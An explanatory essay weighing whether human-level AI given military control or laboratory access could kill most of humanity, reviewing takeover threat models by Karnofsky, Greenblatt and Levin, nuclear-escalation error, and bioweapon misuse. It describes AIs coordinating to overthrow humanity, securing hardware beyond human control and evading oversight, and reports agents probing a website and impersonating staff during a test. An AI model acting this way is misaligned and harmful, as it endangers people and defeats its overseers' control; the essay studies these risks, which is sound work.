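# Could AI Short of Superintelligence Kill Most of Humanity? Military Control, Laboratory Access and the Case Against

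## What the question asks

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk, the risk of worldwide disasters, ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill most of humanity without being far more intelligent than people. The question concerns a system roughly as able as a skilled person, to which people have given control of weapons or the means to run biological experiments. Public warnings usually concern more powerful systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, for instance, describes researchers at the AI company Anthropic warning that rogue versions of superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

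*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. First, people might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI might help escalate a military crisis. Second, AI might speed up biology and other sciences beyond what people can understand or govern. Third, people might lose control of an AI with superhuman planning ability, the scenario that researchers discuss most and link most directly to extinction. In this account, only the third route requires a superhuman system, so the case for danger from lesser systems rests mainly on war and biology.

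### Terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, words it as a system that "greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. Sub-superintelligent AI is about as capable as skilled humans overall, though it may be faster, more numerous or better at some tasks.

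Military control means authority over the use of force. It can range from advising commanders, to choosing targets, to launching weapons without human approval. Laboratory access means the ability to get biological experiments done, whether through automated equipment, contractors or human helpers. An AI that only answers questions about biology does not have laboratory access.

The line between superintelligence and lesser AI is hard to draw because real systems are stronger in some domains than in others. A scale on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, grades machine performance one domain at a time. From lowest to highest, the grades are subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman and optimal (no better performance is possible). A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive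 domain, but nobody has settled how many weak domains a system can have and still count as one.

Speed and numbers also make it harder to say what counts as superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence alongside quality superintelligence. It defines the collective kind as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. Ten thousand copies of a program no better than a good engineer might therefore count as superintelligent, or might not. Someone who counts them as a superintelligence can believe that they might kill billions and still hold that AI short of superintelligence could not. Judging each copy by itself avoids settling the question by definition.

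### What AI can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step.

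AI models have done less well at work that calls for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by the time people took. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could finish doubled every four months. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, with the clearest gains in work such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.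 The weakness may not last, since METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Figures from inside an AI company are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company uses coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, in its research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

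*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, to argue that popular forecasts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task that AI completes with 80% success at 33 times the length found in OpenAI's own work and 41 times that found in Google's. This gap seems a good reason to distrust benchmarks as a measure of practical ability. It is less reassuring about the pace of change, since OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

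These measurements place the AI of late 2026 below superintelligence, though none of them concerns weapons or laboratories. It is far better than any human at some tasks and unreliable at others. The question is therefore about existing systems or slightly better ones.

### Millions, most, or all

People who argue about AI and the end of humanity often have different events in mind. Axios notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI authors in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the framing, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something just as bad. Because those answers combine extinction with other outcomes, they can't be converted into a number of deaths.

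The term "existential risk", common in this literature, also causes confusion because it covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. It would exclude a disaster that killed five billion people if humanity fully recovered, but could include a permanent tyranny that killed far fewer.

A catastrophe with millions dead, the death of most people, and extinction are different outcomes. Researchers have no single definition of a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets it at 10% of the world's population. The death of most people would mean more than 4.1 billion deaths, based on the projection of 8.2 billion people for July 2026 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). United Nations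 projections, as presented in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), put the total at 8.3 billion, which raises the threshold to 4.15 billion.

| Outcome | Deaths | Share of humanity | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe (lower threshold) | 10 million | 0.12% | 8.19 billion |
| Global catastrophe (higher threshold) | 820 million | 10% | 7.38 billion |
| Death of most people | more than 4.1 billion | more than 50% | fewer than 4.1 billion |
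| Extinction | 8.2 billion | 100% | none |

Half of humanity is about 4.1 billion people. An attack that killed 100 million would be among the worst events in history, but killing half of humanity would take 41 times as many deaths. Evidence that AI could help cause a terrible disaster is therefore far from enough to show that it could kill most people.

Extinction is a higher threshold still. Halving the population once would kill 4.1 billion people. Ten halvings would leave about 8 million people alive, twenty would leave about 7,800, and it would take about 33 to get down to the last person. Later halvings would probably also be harder than earlier ones, because the survivors would tend to be the people hardest to reach. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments in which humans live, and leave any survivors unable to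 sustain themselves or reproduce. He calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats in combination. Some of the best-known work uses extinction as its threshold, including a study by the American research organisation RAND. A finding that AI would struggle to cause extinction leaves open whether it could kill half of humanity.

### Four questions in one

The question is also conditional: it takes the military control or the laboratory access as given. This removes one of the main obstacles in the usual accounts of rogue AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, found that present systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. An AI whose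 owners have already connected it to weapons has no need to gain access to them. On the other hand, even a firm "yes" under this condition would leave open how likely the condition is to come about. Anyone who wants to know the size of the actual risk has four things to estimate:

1. Would people grant an AI this control or access?
2. Would it lead to an attempt at mass killing? People might direct the AI to kill (misuse), or the AI might pursue aims that its developers did not intend (misalignment). Error belongs here as well, since a system that mistakes a false alarm for an attack could start a war that nobody wanted.
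3. Would the attempt work, in spite of safeguards and human resistance?
4. Would the deaths pass half of humanity?

Suppose the chances are 50% that people grant the access, 30% that an attempt at mass killing follows, 40% that the attempt works and 20% that the deaths then pass half of humanity. Multiplying these gives a 1.2% chance that all four happen. The numbers are invented to show how the answers combine and are not estimates.

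0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.012

Each of the four chances is moderate, but multiplied together they give 1.2%, or about 1 in 83. Someone who takes the access as given would leave out the 50% and get 2.4%.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if each number is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Write G for people granting access, A for an attempt at mass killing, W for the attempt working and H for the deaths passing half of humanity, with a vertical bar for "given". The rule is then:

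P(all four) = P(G) × P(A | G) × P(W | G, A) × P(H | G, A, W)

Estimating each step on its own instead is an easy mistake, and it can cause a large error. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In the careless world the four chances are 90%, 50%, 70% and 35%. In the careful world they are 10%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The averages are still 50%, 30%, 40% and 20%. But the chance of the outcome is 11% in the careless world and almost zero in the careful one, so the overall chance is about 5.5%, more than four times the 1.2% found by multiplying the averages. A war between great powers could link the steps in this way if it made governments hasty in handing control to AI, more willing to use AI for mass killing and less able to limit the damage.

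Dependence can also lower the figure. If officials grant control only to systems that have passed demanding tests, and the tests work, the chance of an attempt given access might be 10% instead of 30%, and the product would fall to 0.4%.

The estimate also depends on how many steps the story is divided into. An analyst who divides it into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance gets 11%, but might have given a much higher figure if asked about the whole story at once. A small product is weak evidence unless the analyst has a reason for each probability in it.

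Multiplying probabilities along one chain of events also leaves out other ways of reaching the same result. The debate about AI short of superintelligence involves four main pathways. A nuclear war that AI helped start or failed to prevent would kill people through blast, fire and radiation. Failed harvests would kill by hunger, most plausibly after smoke from burning cities dimmed the sunlight and cooled the climate, an effect called nuclear winter. An AI with laboratory access, or people working with its help, could cause an epidemic by producing and releasing a disease. Automated weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, could kill people directly.

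If the four pathways were independent and each had the invented 1.2% chance, the chance that at least one killed most of humanity would be 1 − 0.988⁴, or about 4.7%. But they are not independent. Famine on this scale would largely result from nuclear war, so treating the two as separate chances counts some of the same events twice.

Deaths from several pathways can add up to most of humanity even when no single pathway would kill that many. A war that killed 30% of humanity and an epidemic that then killed 30% of the survivors would each miss the threshold, but together they would kill 51%. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it realistic to expect that some catastrophes would trigger others, and he argues that a civilisation already damaged by one might be less resilient to the next. He also says that the complexity of such combinations makes their likelihood hard to estimate.

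## The case that human-level AI in large numbers is enough

The best-known argument that AI no smarter than people could overpower them rests on the number of copies that could run at once. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing every human. He leaves aside why AIs would want to do this. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and asks whether they could succeed.

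Karnofsky argues that AI could endanger humanity without having abilities far beyond any human's. Earlier writers on this danger, especially Bostrom, described an AI that did have such abilities and could, for example, invent weapons that no army could resist.

### From one system to 300 million

He starts with a single AI system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and supposes that it arrives around 2036. Developers first train such a system, a one-off process in which it acquires its abilities, and afterwards run it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Whoever trained the system could then use the same amount of computing to run copies of it:

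10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that this is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The last comparison is low, because software can work all 168 hours of the week. At that rate, 317 million copies would do the work of 1.3 billion people working 40-hour weeks.

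Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. Copies that did paid work could earn money to rent more hardware, which might take their number into the billions. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same machines. Each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, so together they could form an economy at least as large as the human one. He concludes that a population of this size, with human skills and the aim of disempowering humanity, would threaten civilisation whatever means it chose.

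The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the computing needed to train the model and the computing needed to run it, and that ratio is uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. Using the central estimate for running alone would cut the number of copies to 32 million, although he notes that using central estimates throughout would raise it, because training would then take more computing as well.

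During the growth stage, AIs that can research how to run more copies can probably also research how to build better AI. The population might then include superintelligent systems before it was strong enough to defeat anyone, and the argument would no longer be about human-level AI.

### What has held up since 2022

The large numbers now look realistic for the AI industry as a whole. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many AI agents the world's newest chips could run. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, since this memory limits chip production. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run.

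Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that companies' AI chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on the best models at the same time, matching the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These figures are upper limits because companies also need chips for training and experiments. If a fifth of the chips ran agents, the range for the best models would be about 7 to 34 million.

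Karnofsky's 300 million copies, however, belonged to a single developer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) put OpenAI's capacity at about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide partly because there is no settled way to convert a model's output into human work. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Dividing that by the roughly 240,000 tokens a person thinks in a day gives about 80 million workers. Dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million.

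Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6 in the most recent year measured. If OpenAI's capacity grew at either rate and its models needed no more computing power to run, 7 million digital workers would become 300 million in roughly two and a half to three years. That would be in 2028, well before Karnofsky's date of 2036.

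He assumes that the copies have human-level ability, which is not yet true. The 7 million figure covers only tasks that AI can already do, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks. A hundred million such agents would be a very large workforce, but only for the jobs they can do.

The assumption that a system takes little computing power to run has become less secure. Newer models often reach better answers by computing for longer on each question, which shifts computing from training to use. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if this trend continues in the models that customers use, it will reduce the impact of the first human-level systems. If the first such system needed 1,000 times as much computing per copy as Karnofsky assumed, his 300 million copies would shrink to 300,000, which is smaller than many armies.

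Human-level systems might not stay so few. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and at that rate it would fall a thousandfold in under three years. AI is already cheap on tasks it can do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging would cost $50 to $100 if a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. The high cost Ord describes therefore seems to delay large numbers of human-level systems rather than rule them out, and the delay would give people time to study the first ones while there were few of them.

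A developer also probably wouldn't have much hardware to spare. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). OpenAI researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Most new copies would therefore be busy with somebody's work, which limits what a developer could do with them. This limit does little to weaken Karnofsky's argument, because he expects AIs to spread through the economy in this way before they turn on anyone.

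That spread is under way but uneven. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

### Bodies, rivals and warnings

The most familiar objection Karnofsky answers is that AI has no body. He replies that it could act through human allies, remotely operated machines and money. He compares AIs with a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would worry about those humans, and so should worry about AIs too.

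The comparison seems right about what AIs could reach, but it understates how exposed they would be. People on another planet would have their own power stations, while AIs run in data centres on Earth that human workers supply and repair. Karnofsky accepts that the possibility of being switched off would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he argues in an appendix that a large population of them could probably secure hardware beyond human control before people acted. AIs that already had military control would have less need for such hardware.

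Some contributors to online forums on AI risk argue that an AI much better at strategy than its opponents could kill everyone with only modest improvements to ordinary weapons. They are answering sceptics who see no plausible way for a computer program to do this. Others have usually replied to these sceptics by imagining exotic future technology. The contributors point instead to lopsided wars such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which the winners used a few large advantages in ordinary ways. They argue that individual people could offer almost no resistance once governments and armies had fallen.

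This version needs no exotic weapons, but it assumes superintelligence, because its strategist is vastly superhuman. Karnofsky's argument does not assume superintelligence, but his AIs still have to develop powerful weapons or gain control of existing ones. Extending the conclusion to human-level AI with ordinary weapons requires assuming that numbers can substitute for superior strategy. They may, up to a point, since a large staff can plan more thoroughly than a small one. But a million competent officers are not the strategic equal of one brilliant general, and neither argument shows otherwise. The Aztec case also offers mixed support, since the Spanish fought alongside many thousands of local allies.

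Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so rival systems would hold each other in check. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable answer to many fears about military technology, but he thinks it fails here. He argues that if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs relative to that of humans.

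The reply is valid, but it assumes that AIs from rival developers would take the same side, which the objector doubts. Suppose that one developer's model is hostile and accounts for a fifth of the 33 to 171 million agents in the Epoch AI estimate. Then 7 to 34 million agents would be hostile, and four times as many would be helping the humans who opposed them. Comparing all AIs with all humans would then be a mistake.

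Karnofsky's whole case depends on this assumption of a shared hostile aim, which he says he is not defending. It could fail in two ways. AIs might not be hostile, and there is now experimental evidence on that question. Or they might be hostile but unable to act together, because they want different things, cannot trust each other or cannot plan without people noticing. The assumption is most plausible for copies of a single model. The copies share the same training, so a hidden flaw in one is probably present in the rest, and 100 million copies might agree more readily than 100 million people. It is less plausible for models that competing companies and hostile states have trained separately.

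Rivalry between AIs could even make matters worse. Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass death. One AI may therefore still be able to do terrible damage even if a balance of power keeps any of them from ruling the world.

Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but he thinks an AI takeover could still start suddenly. He compares it to a civil war or revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together. Until then, in his scenario, AIs mostly behave well, and the scattered incidents don't persuade the world to stop using them.

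Scattered incidents have occurred. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three from October 2026, in which AI agents probed the group's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during another organisation's test of AI behaviour. The agents reached no private data. It is mildly reassuring that people caught them, and human-level systems should make more such mistakes than a superintelligence would. But the objection also requires somebody to give up a profitable or militarily useful system because of such a sign, and the revolution analogy gives little reason to expect that.

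### How many people a takeover would kill

Defeat in Karnofsky's sense would not necessarily kill most people, because it includes cases where humans are contained rather than killed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power from humans, about 50% of living people would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

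"In expectation" means on average across the possible outcomes, each weighted by its likelihood. An even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying would come to 50%, so the figure is not a forecast that half of humanity would die. Greenblatt also counts some fates that people would consider as bad as death, such as having an AI rewire one's mind without consent.

Greenblatt considers three causes of death, of which industrial expansion contributes most. AIs with full control of the Earth might build so much that they destroyed the conditions people need to live, even if they had no particular wish to harm anyone. He thinks the AIs would have to give up very little to avoid this. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight motive to spare people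 might be enough.

He puts the chance that AIs would have such a motive at about 85%, and the chance that it would still fail to protect people at about 20%, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. This gives a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and is enough to protect people. After allowing for AIs that care about people a great deal and AIs that have no interest in rapid expansion, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.

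The other two causes are the takeover itself, because killing people might help the AIs win or keep power, and an active wish to kill or transform people, which he thinks is unlikely.

| Cause | Chance that many die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself (if expansion has not caused extinction) | no figure | 5% | about 25% |
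| Active wish to kill or transform people | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| All causes together | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he thinks that about 35% of people would die. The total is then:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He does not show how he reached the 35%, but his other estimates give nearly the same figure. They imply that, in cases without extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and hostile motives perhaps 3%. If the three causes are independent, the share killed is 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 36%.

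Much of this total depends on AI well beyond human level. Systems comparable to skilled people could not build industry on a scale that could boil the oceans, one of Greenblatt's examples, although he allows that their successors might. If we leave out expansion and combine the other two causes in the same way, expected deaths are about 30% of humanity and the chance of extinction is about 9%. By these estimates, a takeover by human-level AI would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but on average it would kill less than half of humanity.

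### Why weaker AI might kill a larger share

Greenblatt gives a reason why 30% could be too low for weaker systems. He says that the takeover itself might kill most people or almost nobody, and that a higher death toll is more likely if the AIs are less powerful. A superintelligence that was certain of winning could leave people alive without putting its victory at risk. A weaker AI would find it harder to be confident of winning without killing more of its opponents, and survivors could still threaten it afterward.

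One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the notes goes further, arguing that almost any hostile AI that was not all-powerful would benefit from killing nearly everyone. The commenter reasons that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole has to worry about human counter-attacks.

Greenblatt disagrees, arguing that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless because killing people provokes resistance and loses allies. An AI slowly gaining power would often do better to wait. He also asks whether killing 90% of people instead of 30% would improve an AI's chances at all. If it wouldn't, an AI would have less reason to kill more than half of humanity. His critics answer that coup leaders spare people because they want a population to govern, and that an AI would not want one. That answer seems weakest for human-level AI, which would still depend on human labour and so have a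 practical reason to keep many people alive.

The claim also concerns only takeovers that succeed, and weaker AI is less likely to succeed. Weaker AI could therefore kill more people when it does take over and still be the smaller danger overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong AI has a 40% chance of taking over and would kill 40% of people if it did, while a weak one has a 5% chance and would kill 70%. The expected deaths are 16% of humanity for the strong AI and 3.5% for the weak one. Greenblatt adds that failed attempts could kill many people too, which would narrow the gap.

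### Disagreement over the numbers

Much of the argument about Greenblatt's estimate is over whether AIs would care about people even slightly. Greenblatt puts the chance at 85%. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's site puts it at 10–15% at most, reasoning that if developers had managed to make AIs care about humans in the right way, there would probably have been no takeover. Using 15% in Greenblatt's calculation would raise the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity from about 25% to above 80%.

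Greenblatt has become less optimistic, and in the LessWrong discussion he raises the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and of something effectively like extinction to perhaps 25%. He says his hope rests more on trade than on kindness, because other powerful beings, such as alien civilisations the AIs might one day meet, could reward them for keeping humans alive. Nobody has evidence about such trades, so this part of the estimate is little more than conjecture.

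The most developed published disagreement comes from Levin (2026), who puts expected deaths given a takeover at about 89% of humanity. He thinks a takeover would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw a disaster coming would fight, so the AI would either lose or have reason to kill the survivors. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that when today's AIs defy people, they tend to do so irrationally, so a rogue system might not weigh the drawbacks of killing as carefully as Greenblatt supposes.

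Levin's overall forecast, without assuming a takeover, is a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and the second kills half of all people on average: (29 + 4) ÷ 37. But Greenblatt's definition also covers takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, his figure would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. The two estimates may therefore differ partly because Levin and Greenblatt define takeover differently.

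Levin is also writing about superintelligence. He considers intermediate death tolls unlikely partly because an AI whose powers were growing exponentially could soon have the capacity to kill humanity many times over. A human-level system with a fixed set of weapons would lack that spare capacity. It could run out of weapons or meet effective resistance after killing a tenth or a third of humanity, so intermediate death tolls are easier to imagine for weaker AI.

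## The case that misuse or error is enough

Karnofsky and Greenblatt both describe AIs that turn against people. Other writers think a catastrophe could happen even if no AI has hidden aims or a plan to defeat humanity. A leader could start a nuclear war because of bad information from a machine, a malicious person could use an obedient AI to do something that once took rare skill, or officials could trust a mediocre system with a job it cannot do.

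### Error under pressure

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation or overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin works on security policy at Stanford University. On this view, a human leader still makes the fatal decision, but AI changes what the leader sees and how long the leader has to think.

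*The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2018), a paper on social media and nuclear conflict, describes blind spots in human judgment that are older than AI. It distinguishes fast thinking, which relies on intuition, from slow thinking, which relies on careful analysis. Fast thinking works well in daily life, but Slovic and Lin think it may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons, because the consequences lie outside anyone's direct experience.

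One failing of fast thinking is "psychic numbing", in which people's concern rises steeply for the first life at risk, then flattens, and sometimes falls as the number grows. If every life counts equally, the value of protecting lives should rise in proportion to the number at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths. Then 100 million deaths would feel only ten times as bad as one million, and a planner might approve an attack they would reject if they counted every death equally.

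Leaders also tend to avoid hard trade-offs. They may pursue the goal that matters most to them rather than weigh national security against the lives of enemy civilians. Ordinary citizens might not restrain them. Slovic and Lin cite a survey in which almost 60% of Americans, asked about an imagined war with Iran, put protecting US troops and achieving American war aims first, even if that meant deliberately killing millions of foreign civilians.

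One fear in 2018 was that social media would push leaders towards fast thinking by spreading information and falsehoods quickly, without fact-checkers. The same worry seems reasonable for AI, which can produce convincing reports faster than anyone can check them. But the psychological findings come from people making decisions without AI, so they don't show how much worse AI would make things.

A chatbot's error nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (September 2026). The military had received a report that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report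 and found that a chatbot used by the analyst who wrote it had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The account rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published by the news site The Intercept, Biddle (2026) uses the incident to argue that people who fear rogue AI are watching for the wrong danger, since the chatbot was under direct human supervision. He also writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, which is a large leap. Boarding the ship would have had to lead to fighting, the fighting to a nuclear exchange, and the exchange to everyone's death, and leaders could have stopped at several points along the way. His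 point about supervision is stronger, because one person passed the error on and others prepared to act on it. People caught this error in time, but after a warning of incoming missiles they would have only minutes to catch one.

AI could also raise the risk of war by working well, or by seeming to. A World Economic Forum (2018) article quotes Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, as saying that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability". The article describes a hypothetical system that combines drone, satellite and social media data into a complete picture of a country's weapons and defences. If that country believed the system worked, whether or not it did, it might fear losing its forces in a first strike and take desperate steps to restore its ability to hit back.

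Agahi (2026), however, notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that advances in AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. If so, less capable AI might be more dangerous than very capable AI, because it would raise more false alarms and catch fewer of them. But Geist worries that better surveillance gives an adversary more reason for fear, which might lead to accidental war even if false alarms became rarer.

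Slovic and Lin explain how a nuclear war could start, but the number of deaths would depend on the weapons and their effects, whatever part AI played in the decision. Drawing on the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, they wrote in 2018 that the expected death toll from carrying out the US nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961, as hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs. Even 200 million is only about 5% of half of today's population. Ellsberg thought the plan risked killing nearly everyone in the northern hemisphere, which would be well over half of humanity, but the planners' estimates were far lower. A death toll in the billions would require effects the planners did not count, such as famine.

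### Skill for people who want to kill

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is more worried about biology. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the same person rarely has both. Someone able to deliberately cause an epidemic is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill.

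There are exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither caused an epidemic, which Amodei thinks was beyond their abilities. He fears that AI will remove this protection by giving expert help to anyone who asks, much as technical support helps a novice with a computer.

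A rough calculation shows why this could matter so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people have the skill and one in a million of them has the motive. Then suppose that AI extends the skill to 100 million people, of whom one in 100,000 has the motive. The expected number of people with both is:

Before: 30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03

After: 100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000

In cases of misuse, a person makes the fatal decision and the AI does what that person asks. The person can also plan and judge when to act, so the AI needs no long-term strategy of its own. Misuse could therefore be possible years before any AI was able to attempt a takeover. But one person can direct only so many AI systems at once, a limit that would not apply to a large population of hostile AIs.

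Amodei's essay is mostly about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and runs in millions of copies, which is close to superintelligence, but his argument about misuse also applies to much less capable AI. He thought existing models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree but no special training in biology make a biological weapon. He cites Anthropic's measurements of this kind of help from mid-2025.

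Sceptics have told him that the necessary information was already on Google, and later that models could offer theory but no practical help. He thinks both objections underestimate how fast the technology is improving. He thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who want to kill may not use AI to cause an epidemic even when they could. An epidemic could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. Causing one might also take months of patient work. If only one of the 1,000 people in the example would persist, that person might still fail.

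Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". He says that motives can change and that some ideological terrorists are very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He thinks an attack probably would not happen as soon as the means became widely available, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

The disagreement is over how many people would try. Few have attempted such an attack, but almost everyone who might have wanted to lacked the skill, and many of them probably never considered it, so history is a poor guide to how many would try if the skill were easy to get. Amodei replies that the motive "only has to materialize once", but an attempt also has to succeed, and even a successful attack could fall far short of killing billions.

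In this argument, less capable AI is more dangerous mainly because it comes sooner and spreads more widely. Amodei says Anthropic's filters for blocking dangerous answers about biology account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors will omit such filters to save money. A weaker model with no filter could then be more dangerous than a stronger one with good filters. With equal safeguards, though, he expects stronger models to make worse attacks possible.

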